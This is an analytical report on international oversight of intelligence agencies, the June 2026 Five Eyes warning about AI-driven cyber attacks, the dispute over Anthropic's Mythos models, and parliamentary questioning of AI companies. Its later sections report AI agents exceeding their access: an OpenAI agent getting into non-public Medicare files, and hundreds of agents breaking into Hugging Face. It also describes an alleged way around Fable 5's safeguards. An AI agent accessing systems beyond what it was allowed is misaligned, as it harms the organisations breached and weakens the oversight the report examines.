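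Governments want to share more with their allies. In May 2026, defence officials from the Five Eyes countries met at the Pentagon to discuss Project Arcadia, a common data system meant to give all five countries' forces the same picture of a battlefield (War Department, *Partner Nations Hammer Out Foundation for Digital Transformation at Leadership Summit*). In August, the five countries' interior ministers discussed using AI against terrorism, drug smuggling and scams (Daily Sabah, *'Five Eyes' intel alliance weighs using AI to combat terrorism*).

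When an intelligence agency sends data abroad, its own reviewer can check whether the transfer was allowed, but not what the recipient does with the data. Reviewers noticed this problem long before AI made it more pressing. *Legality in case of international intelligence cooperation*, part of a 2017 study by the European Union's Fundamental Rights Agency, quotes a member of one expert body who told the agency that they "always follow one end of the string and the other end is not known".

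### A foreign system in New Zealand

New Zealand's GCSB agreed in 2012 to host equipment that a foreign partner supplied and controlled. The equipment selected some of the signals the GCSB collected and sent them to the partner, which combined them with other information to help find remote targets. The system ran from 2013 until it broke down in 2020. GCSB staff had recognised before signing that it could support military action, but the inquiry found no evidence that anyone told the minister. Senior managers and lawyers then lost sight of the system. They rediscovered it in 2020, after concerns arose about another partner's system, and told the Inspector-General.

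Horsley (2024), in *Inquiry into GCSB's hosting of a foreign capability*, found that a foreign partner's system hosted by the GCSB had been given tasks on at least 45 occasions, some apparently without the GCSB's knowledge. The agency had kept poor records, carried out no audits and skipped the reviews required by its agreement with the partner. Hosting the system was lawful because a ministerial authorisation to share intelligence was broad enough to cover it, but Horsley considered it improper not to involve the minister. He could not establish whether New Zealand's data had supported military action.

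Poor records were part of the reason. Horsley also could not access the partner's systems or discuss them with the partner agency, and the GCSB knew little about the wider programme. Even with perfect records in Wellington, he would have seen only New Zealand's part. The partner's own overseer, if it has one, might have been able to see the rest.

GCSB (2024) accepted the Inspector-General's recommendations, including a register of systems in New Zealand that foreign partners operate and a process for showing his office new international agreements. These measures should help him find out about such systems sooner, but he still has no way to follow the data abroad.

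### Who decides what a reviewer may see

Even inside their own country, reviewers may not be able to read everything, because the country that supplied a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it and how the recipient may use it. This is called originator control, or the third-party rule. It is useful because a careless disclosure could expose a source, and a service that can't trust its partners with secrets will stop sharing them. Governments publish few of the agreements that contain the rule. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* describes a 1961 security agreement between the United States and Britain as a "rare glimpse" of the rule.

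The third-party rule can restrict review, depending on whether reviewers count as third parties. If an American agency sends a British one a report about a suspect, the British agency can't pass it to France without American permission. If the British reviewer also counts as a third party, the Americans can decide whether the reviewer reads the report. According to the Fundamental Rights Agency's *Surveillance by intelligence services*, services use the rule to keep reviewers away from anything that concerns international cooperation.

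Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden do not treat the reviewer as a third party (*Oversight of international intelligence cooperation*). In Germany, a member of one oversight commission was unsure how far the third-party rule limited its work, since the law the commission applied mentioned no limit. Germany's constitutional court then ruled in 2020 that oversight must cover the foreign intelligence service's handling of information from abroad, despite the rule.

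Treating reviewers as insiders lets the Dutch reviewer read what a Norwegian service sent to the Netherlands, but not discuss it with the Norwegian reviewer.

### The Five Eyes council

The Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council (FIORC) brings together seven review bodies: the Inspectors-General of Australia and New Zealand, New Zealand's Commissioners of Intelligence Warrants, Britain's IPCO, Canada's NSIRA and Intelligence Commissioner, and the Inspector General of the US Intelligence Community. All are "non-political", so committees of legislators such as the ISC do not belong. People easily mistake the council for part of the intelligence partnership. In June 2026 NDTV's *'The Timeline Is Months'* wrongly credited it with a public warning about AI.

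The original charter, which the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council (2024) has published, is not legally binding, and any member can leave by giving notice. Members meet in person at least once a year and hold secure remote meetings every quarter. They exchange views, compare methods and look for areas where they may cooperate on reviews and share results. Members also acknowledge in the charter that how much they may tell each other can depend on agreements between the agencies they review, so an agency can help limit what reviewers share about its own conduct.

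Members agreed a revised charter in October 2025, and it has since come into force. The council's summary mentions changes to its structure and a secretariat that rotates among members, but no change to the limits on sharing. The American member's office had previously housed the secretariat. The summary does not explain the move, but rotation spreads the work and makes the council less dependent on an office whose head the US president can dismiss.

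Losing experienced members was a practical concern by 2025. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *2024 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council* calls four of the American participants in the November 2024 meeting "former" inspectors general of the CIA, the Justice Department, the Defense Department and the Intelligence Community. All four had left their posts within a year of the meeting. President Trump dismissed Robert Storch of the Defense Department in January 2025, while Michael Horowitz of the Justice Department moved to a similar post at the Federal Reserve.

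### From Canberra to London

The 2024 meeting, in Canberra and Sydney, dealt mostly with how the reviewers could help each other. Members talked about recruiting staff, handling complaints and lending employees to each other. IPCO had already sent someone to NSIRA for a short period. Australia, Canada and New Zealand were open to more exchanges, while the British and American members expected to wait one or two years.

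The members discussed AI during part of one session. The Australians described their preliminary inquiry, which relied on written questions. The American delegates were exploring the use of AI in their own oversight work, but most of the others lacked the resources to do so. The members also set up six networks to work between meetings on law, technology, staffing, inspections, transparency and oversight during conflicts. They wanted the technology network to concentrate on commercial data and services.

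AI had a larger place on the agenda when the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council met in London from 13 to 17 October 2025, according to the council's summary. Sir Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, hosted the meeting, and the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ spoke on the first day about the value of independent oversight. In the session on AI, IPCO explained its "scope of interest", Australia described its inquiry again, and New Zealand and NSIRA outlined their past and planned work. The summary mentions no American contribution to this session.

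These presentations could save other members work, because each presenter had tried something different. The summary does not mention any agreed definition of AI, common test or comparison of findings about the same product. Canada's review of AI across government cannot be credited to the meeting, because NSIRA notified ministers of it only ten days after the meeting ended and must have been well into planning it by then.

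IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel probably offered the most useful help. Its chair, Muffy Calder, and member Karen Danesi led a discussion of proportionality in AI development, agencies' uses of AI, and the risks of large language models. At the start of his 2026–27 programme, New Zealand's Inspector-General had a deputy, an office manager, and three legal and investigative staff. An office of that size can't easily employ its own panel of computer scientists, but it can use the British panel's questions without asking anyone for secret information.

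The members also discussed software vulnerabilities that agencies keep secret. An agency that finds a flaw in a phone's software can tell the manufacturer, who will fix it, or keep quiet and use the flaw to break into a target's phone. Keeping quiet leaves everyone else with that phone exposed, including people in allied countries. The Australian Signals Directorate has a written framework for making this choice, and the Australian Inspector-General explained how their office oversees its use. Members saw value in sharing guidance on how to review such decisions afterwards.

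Horsley's plans for the following year include a review of how the GCSB makes the same choice. Horsley (2026) describes it in *Work Programme 2026-27* as a more focused version of a review he had proposed before. The London discussion may therefore have influenced its focus, but he does not mention that discussion.

Jeremy Kirkland, the inspector general of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, led the session on open-source data, meaning information that agencies can gather or buy without secret methods. Members compared their countries' laws and agreed that they needed to keep working together. Cooperation should be easier here than on intercepted messages. If two agencies buy the same search tool from a company, no foreign service supplied it, so originator control gives reviewers less reason to withhold their findings about it from each other. They would still have to follow national secrecy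 laws, because an agency may classify its use of the tool.

On the last day Horsley led a discussion about staying independent "in a changing geopolitical world". Members described risks to oversight in their own countries and emphasised clear boundaries and good relations with the media. The summary does not name the countries or the risks. The Five Eyes partnership was under strain. Vucetic and Ben Jaffel (2026), in *5 Myths About the Five Eyes*, write that in 2025 the Trump administration threatened to remove Canada during a tariff dispute, and that Britain reportedly stopped sharing intelligence on the Caribbean for fear that the US military might use it illegally.

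They also call it a myth that the Five Eyes operates under strict oversight, since review bodies often struggle to restrain the agencies. That is a fair criticism of the partnership's record on mass surveillance, but they do not examine the council or whether it makes oversight better or worse. They observe that agencies cooperate much as before despite quarrels between governments, which suggests that reviewers can't expect political tension to reduce the amount of shared material they have to check.

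The council planned its next meeting for Wellington in December 2026, with Horsley as host. He warned in his work programme that organising it would "involve all hands", and he limited his new reviews partly for that reason. As of 4 December neither he nor the council had published an account of the meeting, so what members said there about AI is unknown. An account may take months to appear. The one for the 2024 meeting describes Horowitz as a former inspector general of the Justice Department, a post he held until mid-2025, which suggests that it was published more than half a year after the meeting.

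### The European group

Review bodies in Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland have gone further than the Five Eyes council in one respect, by investigating the same subject at the same time. In 2015 they started a joint project on how their countries' services exchanged data about foreign terrorist fighters. Each body investigated its own country's services under national law. The five met regularly to compare methods, legal rules and conclusions, but exchanged no classified information.

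CTIVD's *Strengthening oversight of international data exchange between intelligence and security services* (2018) describes the limits on cooperation among five review bodies. None had an explicit legal basis for exchanging data with another review body. They often could not discuss things they all already knew, such as the contents of an agreement between their services. Information that was public in one country could be confidential in another.

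The five warned of an "oversight gap". By their definition, a gap opens if, for example, one country's reviewer may check only data about that country's residents and nobody else can check the data the country sends abroad about foreigners. There is no gap if reviewers on both sides of a border can each fully examine their own side.

They proposed that reviewers should at least be able to discuss the specific agreements between their services, and should then be able to share information that the services have already shared with each other. The second proposal is persuasive because both governments already hold the information, so letting reviewers share it adds little risk. However, the information might have come originally from another country that never agreed to wider access, and a reviewer's comments on it could reveal new secrets, such as doubts about a source.

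Britain's IPCO welcomed the statement (IPCO, *Strengthening oversight*, 2018) and joined the group in 2019. In its annual report for 2018, it predicted that closer cooperation would help develop "a collective approach to human rights standards" for exchanging personal data. In March 2019 the UN's expert on privacy, Joseph Cannataci, told the Human Rights Council that some laws prevent overseers in different countries from even consulting each other (Scoop, *States must bridge privacy gap in intelligence sharing*, 2019).

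The group adopted a charter and the name Intelligence Oversight Working Group in December 2019, and two Swedish bodies joined in October 2022 (CTIVD's *International cooperation between oversight bodies*). Its new charter of November 2025 also lists Canada's NSIRA as a member (Intelligence Oversight Working Group, 2025). NSIRA and IPCO now belong to both groups and can share methods between them.

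| | Five Eyes council | European group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Seven bodies from five countries | Nine bodies from eight countries, including Britain and Canada |
| Regular meetings | At least one a year in person | Chairs once a year, staff twice |
| Secretariat | In the American member's office until the 2025 revision, now rotating | The host of each meeting |
| Legal force of the charter | None in the original charter | None |
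| Limits on sharing | National law and, in the original charter, the agencies' own agreements | National law and possibly the agencies' own agreements |
| Closest thing to a joint investigation | An agreement in 2024 to support coordinated inspections | Five national investigations, compared without secret material |

The European charter sets out how to start another project. Staff write a proposal with goals, methods and a timetable, and the chairs decide on it. But the charter still allows sharing only within "the boundaries set by national laws". The five reviewers described the same obstacle seven years earlier, and lawmakers would have to remove it.

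### Could reviewers inspect together?

Neither group has published a joint inspection, or a joint finding about any AI system. At the 2024 meeting Horsley raised the idea of inspections across borders, and the members judged joint inspections "currently infeasible". The account of the meeting refers to "challenges inherent to conducting joint inspections" without listing them. Secrecy laws are a likely obstacle, and so is money, since several members could not spare staff even for short exchanges. Members also wanted to protect their independence within their own countries, and chose coordination over collective action.

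Joint reviews by allied countries' inspectors-general could make oversight less effective. An inspector-general answers to one country's law and parliament. If five inspectors had to agree on a finding, the most cautious could weaken it. A foreign inspector might also have to ask the host agency for access, and so be reluctant to criticise it.

Coordinated inspections, in which each reviewer examines its own agency and shares the results, avoid most of these problems. The members supported them in principle and agreed to share their inspection plans where possible. In London, IPCO and the Australian Inspector-General jointly presented a case study on the legal rules for sharing information overseas. The summary includes no coordinated inspection, and it is unclear from the text whether the two bodies had inspected anything together.

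An invented example shows how one might work for AI. An agency in country A trains a model to pick out suspicious phone numbers, partly on data from an agency in country B, and then gives B's agency a copy. A's reviewer can see the training data and the test results but not whether B collected its share lawfully. B's reviewer can check the warrants and see how the model performs on live data, but not how A tested it. The two could proceed as follows:

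1. A's reviewer lists the reference numbers of the batches of data that came from B.
2. B's reviewer checks each batch against the warrants and replies only that it was lawful or unlawful.
3. A's reviewer passes on the share of flagged numbers that proved relevant in testing.
4. B's reviewer compares that figure with the share in live use.

If 8 per cent of the flags were relevant in A's tests but 2 per cent are in B's live use, the model suits B's data badly, and neither reviewer could have learned that alone. The reviewers would exchange two percentages and reference numbers both agencies already have, which would be of little use to an enemy. The law or the agencies would still have to permit the exchange. As with the message classifier, the reviewers still could not tell how many suspicious numbers the model missed.

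Horsley's 2026–27 programme includes a more modest check on sharing. He plans to look at how the GCSB reviews and approves partners' requests for information from one particular source, and may examine a sample of them to see what conditions the GCSB attached and what assurances it received in return. Reviewers in the partners' own countries would have to check whether the partners kept to those conditions.

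## Public warnings about AI: the Five Eyes statement of June 2026 and the international expert report

On 22 June 2026, six senior cyber security officials from the Five Eyes countries published a joint warning to company leaders about AI. They expected frontier models to transform attacks on computer systems and the defences against them, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". None of the five countries' reviewers signed the warning, although at least two news outlets credited it to FIORC, the council in which those reviewers compare methods.

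The officials' main argument, in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), is about time. A flaw in a program becomes dangerous when an attacker learns of it and stays dangerous until the owner installs a fix. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install fixes, and attackers need 40 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack. The company is safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days, the same company is exposed for 25 days. The officials asked leaders to take five practical actions:

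1. Connect fewer systems to the outside world, and isolate those that don't need to be exposed.
2. Install security updates faster, especially on operational systems with long update cycles.
3. Deal with old systems that their makers no longer support.
4. Limit who can reach critical systems, require strong authentication and review permissions regularly.
5. Test the plans for responding to an attack, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

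They also urged companies to use AI to defend themselves, and boards to treat cyber security as a business risk rather than a technical one.

The officials acknowledged that the five actions "are not new", so only the urgency is new. Following this advice would be sensible for a company even if the forecast proved wrong by several years. But the forecast is hard to test because the officials named no model, gave no test results and did not define what would count as a transformation. They expected AI to exceed "current industry expectations" without saying whose. Near the end they made a weaker claim, that a company's assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months. This is easier to defend because acting on it only requires companies to check their assumptions more often.

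### Who signed it

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift* lists each signatory's parent agency and shows that five of the six work for signals intelligence agencies. The table adds the FIORC member, if any, that oversees each parent agency.

| Signatory | Parent agency | FIORC member that checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Stephanie Crowe, Australian Cyber Security Centre | Australian Signals Directorate | Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security |
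| Rajiv Gupta, Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Communications Security Establishment | NSIRA |
| Catriona Robinson, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre | GCSB | Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security |
| Richard Horne, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | GCHQ | IPCO, for surveillance powers |
| David Imbordino, cybersecurity director | National Security Agency (NSA) | Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, in part |
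| Nick Andersen, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Department of Homeland Security | None |

NDTV nevertheless attributed the warning to the alliance's "intelligence oversight bodies". NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) also named FIORC as the author and described it as an alliance of intelligence and security agencies. The Daily Aus' *Five nations have issued a joint warning on advanced AI* correctly reported that the heads of cyber and security agencies had signed the warning.

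The mistake matters because it leads readers to think the warning was checked more than it was. If FIORC's members had published it, readers could have assumed that inspectors had examined the secret evidence and found it sound. But the agencies were vouching for their own assessment, much as an agency does when it applies for a warrant and no judge has yet read the application.

The agencies know things that outsiders don't, since they defend government networks and see attacks that victims never make public. But they can also benefit from issuing warnings, which can help them argue for more money or for early access to companies' models. Officials risk little by warning too early, but would face heavy criticism if they failed to predict a major attack. Some of these agencies also keep certain software flaws secret for their own spying, even as they ask companies to repair flaws faster.

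None of this makes the forecast wrong, but it is a good reason for an independent check. The Inspectors-General of Australia and New Zealand could each ask their own country's agency what evidence it had in June, how old that evidence was and what would have changed its view. In Britain the Intelligence and Security Committee would be better placed to ask than IPCO, because it can look beyond GCHQ's surveillance. A reviewer could then publish one sentence on whether the evidence supported the word "months", without revealing the evidence.

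### The American ban on foreign users

When the warning came out, the US government was in a dispute with the American company Anthropic over the most capable AI models for finding software flaws, which Anthropic had made. In April the company had announced a model called Mythos and given it only to selected partners, including US agencies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers found them. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of the newer Mythos 5, to the public.

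President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June under which developers could voluntarily let the government vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Ten days later his administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to NTD, the company could not easily tell which users the order covered, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to an AI model, and that the order also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute.

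The government's reason is still disputed. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026), a blog post that separates the confirmed facts from the rumours, sets out three accounts:

- Anthropic understood from officials, who told it only verbally, that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method was to ask the model to read a particular program and identify its flaws. The company replied that this had turned up a few simple flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too.
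- Press reports in South Korea and the United States blamed the access that SK Telecom, a South Korean company, had gained to Mythos 5. American officials reportedly suspected the company of ties to China.
- Other commentators connected the order to an NSA test in which Mythos had reportedly broken into secret government systems.

More than one of these may be true. The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift the order. They described the Mythos models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they are right, this ability is already spreading, which supports the Five Eyes officials' warning but weakens the case for restricting one company.

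The two policies also conflicted. On 22 June an NSA official and the acting head of CISA joined their allies in urging companies to defend themselves with AI, while an American order still kept both Anthropic models offline for most users. NDTV reported that American security agencies had advised the government to impose the order. If so, those agencies had an additional reason to want the public to see frontier models as a security threat.

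### A senator's claim that nobody outside could check

On 11 June, Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in only hours. His source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

Warner was speaking at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* wrongly placed the remark in an Intelligence Committee hearing, which could suggest that senators had questioned officials about the test. The Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses: a lawyer for a technology industry association and three people from research institutes. Nobody from the NSA or Anthropic was there to confirm or correct Warner. Three days earlier, Elizabeth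 Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, had complained in a letter that the hearing would lack key witnesses and had asked to hear from administration officials (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

In an Associated Press report of 23 June, carried by the radio station WGAU as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an unnamed US official confirmed that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly secure government systems. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

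The official confirmed only that the model had found flaws, while Warner's "broke into" implies that it had done more. To break into a system, an attacker must also write code that exploits a flaw, reach the system and gain enough control to read or change something. Secret networks are normally separate from the internet, so the testers presumably gave the model access that an outside attacker would first have to gain. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in *The Economist*, later wrote that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", and that he should have added caveats.

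Rudd may have simplified the result for Warner, or Warner may have simplified it for the hearing. The unnamed official may also have wanted to play it down. Outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations is correct. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted that no government agency had publicly confirmed Warner's claim. Social media users then turned his remark into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach.

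Another reason for care is that Warner, according to Straight Arrow, wanted to make testing before release mandatory. Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* gives a longer version of the quotation, in which he thanks God that Anthropic had built the model and warns against relying on voluntary tests by "a less ethical CEO". On 2 June a statement from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) had strongly supported voluntary testing led by the NSA. The two views are consistent if he saw voluntary tests as a first step, but the Mythos result was now his best argument for going further.

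Few people outside the government can learn about such a test, so it was useful that a legislator with access to classified information mentioned it. He could also have asked the NSA for a short public summary. The summary would need to give the number of systems tested, the access the model started with, how much people helped it, how many systems it entered, and how long a skilled human team would have taken. None of these details would show an enemy where the flaws are.

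On 4 August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the Trump administration, calling its standards for judging an AI model's risk to national security opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

### What came after the warning

Some later documents cite the Five Eyes warning, while others only came after it. The American law firm Alston & Bird (2026) published a note about the warning that repeated the officials' claim about months, so the warning did reach lawyers who advise companies. After a breach, directors who ignored a public warning from six officials might struggle to argue in court that they could not have foreseen the risk. But the note is not evidence that any company installed its updates faster.

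The day after the warning, SecurityWorldMarket's *UK and Australia pact on AI security risks* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute and its Australian counterpart would work together on frontier models, including their use in cyber attacks. Ministers agreed to this at a meeting in Canberra. Work on the agreement probably began before the warning, because governments rarely negotiate such a memorandum in a day.

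The five countries' home affairs and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. Australia's minister, Tony Burke, told reporters that the "massive acceleration in the capacity to cause harm" through AI had dominated the talks, according to Daily Sabah. In the official text, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), ministers do not mention the June warning. Their section on AI contains three main points:

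- They committed to work more closely with industry, including by "enabling timely access to frontier models" for secure innovation and cyber security.
- They discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny.
- They shared lessons from national exercises in which officials rehearse an AI emergency.

The ministers' *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué* (New Zealand Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2024) already had a section on the security risks of AI, so the subject was on their agenda before the June warning. The promise of timely access is newer and more interesting. It fits the American ban better than the warning does, because the ban had just shown the other four governments that Washington could cut them off from a model overnight. This is only an inference, because the ministers did not mention the ban either.

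The extra scrutiny they discussed would affect AI companies most, but they published no list of characteristics and did not commit to writing one. Without a list, reviewers cannot later check whether a government applied it.

### An expert review that shows its sources

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. *The release of the international AI safety report 2026* (2026), by the British technology trade association techUK, summarizes the second edition, published on 3 February 2026.

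| | Five Eyes warning | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Six cyber security officials | More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio |
| Length | Three pages | About 200 pages |
| Published evidence | None cited | 1,451 references |
| Backing | Five governments' agencies | More than 30 countries and organisations, including the EU and the UN |
| Main readers | Company boards and executives | Governments |
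| What it offers readers | Five actions | An assessment of the evidence |

The expert report's references allow a sceptical reader to look up the study behind a claim and disagree with it, which nobody outside the agencies can do with the June warning. On cyber security, the experts note that an AI agent finished among the top 5 per cent of teams in a major competition in 2025, and that criminals now buy ready-made AI tools that require less skill. A competition is an imperfect guide to real attacks, because the organisers choose the problems and make sure each can be solved.

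They also say that governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, and may leave society unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report itself can lag behind events. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, nine weeks after the second edition came out, so the section on cyber attacks could not cover the model that governments were arguing about by June. The experts publish shorter updates between editions to reduce this delay. Officials who rely on secret evidence can react faster, but readers can't check that evidence.

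The experts have interests too, since many of them study AI risks and benefit when governments take those risks seriously. Having many authors from different countries limits any one author's influence, but it may also produce cautious compromises.

The 2026 edition's first official use was to inform discussions at the AI Impact Summit in India later that February, though the summit could not make binding rules. The January 2025 edition has an indirect link to a law. California's expert working group on frontier AI drew on it in its own report that June, and the legislature credited the working group in the state's frontier AI law, which the governor signed in September. The international experts may have shaped how the Californians described the risks, but California was already debating such a law in 2024, before the first full edition appeared.

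### Do warnings change what companies do?

General warnings have a mixed record. BT gave Huawei its contract nine months after the official advice against untrusted suppliers. In March and April 2017 the English health service's IT body warned hospitals to install a Microsoft security update. On 12 May the WannaCry ransomware, which spread through the flaw that the update fixed, disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts. The infected trusts were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Most trusts escaped infection, some perhaps because they followed the advice, so the case shows only that a specific and urgent warning can still fail in many places. Hospitals also differ from private companies, which can lose customers after a breach.

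Orders work more reliably than warnings. In November 2021 CISA directed civilian federal agencies to fix listed flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and set a deadline for each. The Five Eyes officials set no deadline and had no power to impose one on most of their readers. A company also moves faster when it has no choice. After the June ban, Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide within hours. That speed doesn't show that the ban was wise, and a mistaken order can do harm just as quickly.

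Companies also respond to evidence about their own products. In the 2026 edition, the international experts record that three major AI companies released models with stronger safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices who wanted biological weapons. The companies did this before the experts wrote about it, so it is not evidence that the report influenced them. It does suggest that companies find it harder to ignore a finding about their own model than a general forecast about all models, though these three had also promised in advance to act on such results.

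Researchers could test the effect of the June warning's second action, faster patching, by scanning companies' internet-facing systems and comparing how long the same firms took to install important updates in the six months before and after 22 June. A shorter time would not prove that the warning worked, since news about Mythos and rising attacks could also have made companies hurry. A comparison with similar firms in Germany or Japan would help a little, but their managers saw the same news. The best evidence would be board papers that cite the warning as the reason for a new budget or deadline, but companies seldom publish those.

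## Legislatures questioning AI companies after the incidents of 2026

In 2026, after AI companies' agents got into other organisations' computers, legislators in Australia, Britain and the United States began to question the companies. Two incidents involved agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In June one agent opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July a large group of agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models.

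### Ninety-seven days

OpenAI had asked an unreleased model, without the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then got into the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. A minister tabled them in Parliament on 23 November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. The delay had three stages:

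1. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a search of billions of past test and training runs.
2. The company waited at least 29 more days, until 10 September, to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours.
3. The news took nine days from the email to reach the Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute.

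The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public about the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. OpenAI says its agent saw no patient records.

A legal deadline for reporting incidents would shorten only the second stage, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't found. The first stage depends on how closely the company watches its agents, and the third was the government's own fault.

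### Two committees and two invitations

Two parliamentary inquiries into AI were already under way. Parliament had set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in August, with 12 members from both houses. Jo Briskey of the governing Labor Party chairs it, and opposition senator Jonno Duniam is co-chair. The breach did not prompt its creation, as Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) had welcomed the government's support for the idea in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* on 20 August, three weeks before OpenAI's email. The other was a Senate inquiry, under Sarah Hanson-Young of the Greens, into the effects of AI and data centres on communities, water and energy.

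Hanson-Young asked OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, to attend a hearing on 1 October, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Neither company sent anyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026) reports that both companies blamed the short notice. That is plausible, since both appeared before the joint committee five days later, but a company facing several inquiries can also choose the one it prefers.

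Australian Senate committees also rely mostly on invitations, according to the Parliament of Australia, although they can order people to attend, answer questions and produce documents. The threat of a summons often persuades reluctant witnesses, according to *The power to compel the attendance of witnesses* (2023), a paper on New South Wales committees. The threat works less well on foreigners. O'Loan (2023) considers it highly unlikely that a New South Wales committee can summon someone who lives outside the state. A federal committee has more authority, but it would still struggle to enforce a summons against an executive who stays in California. Altman declined to appear before the joint committee too, and OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon.

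### What the hearing put on the record

Kwon apologised to the joint committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and that the company should have told those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already apologised in a blog post the week before and had announced that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day searching for other incidents.

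The hearing put several further points on the record:

- OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon added that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter, so they wrote to technical staff and not to ministers.
- He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.
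- OpenAI now spends a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power on alignment, the work of making models do what their users intend.
- It was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports, and promised to notify victims immediately in future, even with partial information.
- Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that his company had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems.

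Kwon's admission about Services Australia matters most because, if victims can't detect these breaches, the public will learn only of those that companies find and choose to report. Orr's reassurance has the same weakness, since the committee could not check whether Anthropic's search would have caught a breach like OpenAI's. Members could have asked whether Anthropic had tested its search on planted breaches. Inspectors could run the same test on software that reads agents' logs.

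Still, the answers are now on the public record, and members can compare them with later events. Kwon said that OpenAI knew of no incidents on Australian websites beyond those already public. If the company turns out to have documented another by 6 October, he gave the committee a false answer.

### American questions

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened his own investigation of OpenAI in the second week of September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. He had more public information to work from than the Australians did. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, had published reports on it on 26 August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Hawley's questions have no legal force unless a committee or subcommittee backs them with a subpoena.

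Members of Congress also received briefings in September. A briefing normally takes place in private, without an oath or a published transcript. Executives may speak more freely there, but the public can't later compare what they said with what happened. Kwon had less freedom to be candid at Australia's hearing because he knew that reporters were listening, but anyone can quote his answers back to him.

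An official at the Federal Trade Commission, a regulator that enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so neither that disclosure nor Hawley can have prompted it. The commission can demand documents and ask a court to enforce the demand. It may well obtain more than any legislature, but it usually keeps the information it collects confidential unless it brings a case, so legislators may not benefit from it for years.

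### Which came first

Companies announced most of their changes before any of these hearings. In the table, the dates of OpenAI's two pauses come from Axios and the Associated Press, and the date of Anthropic's disclosure comes from Anadolu Agency.

| Date in 2026 | Companies | Legislatures and governments |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent gets into the Medicare portal | |
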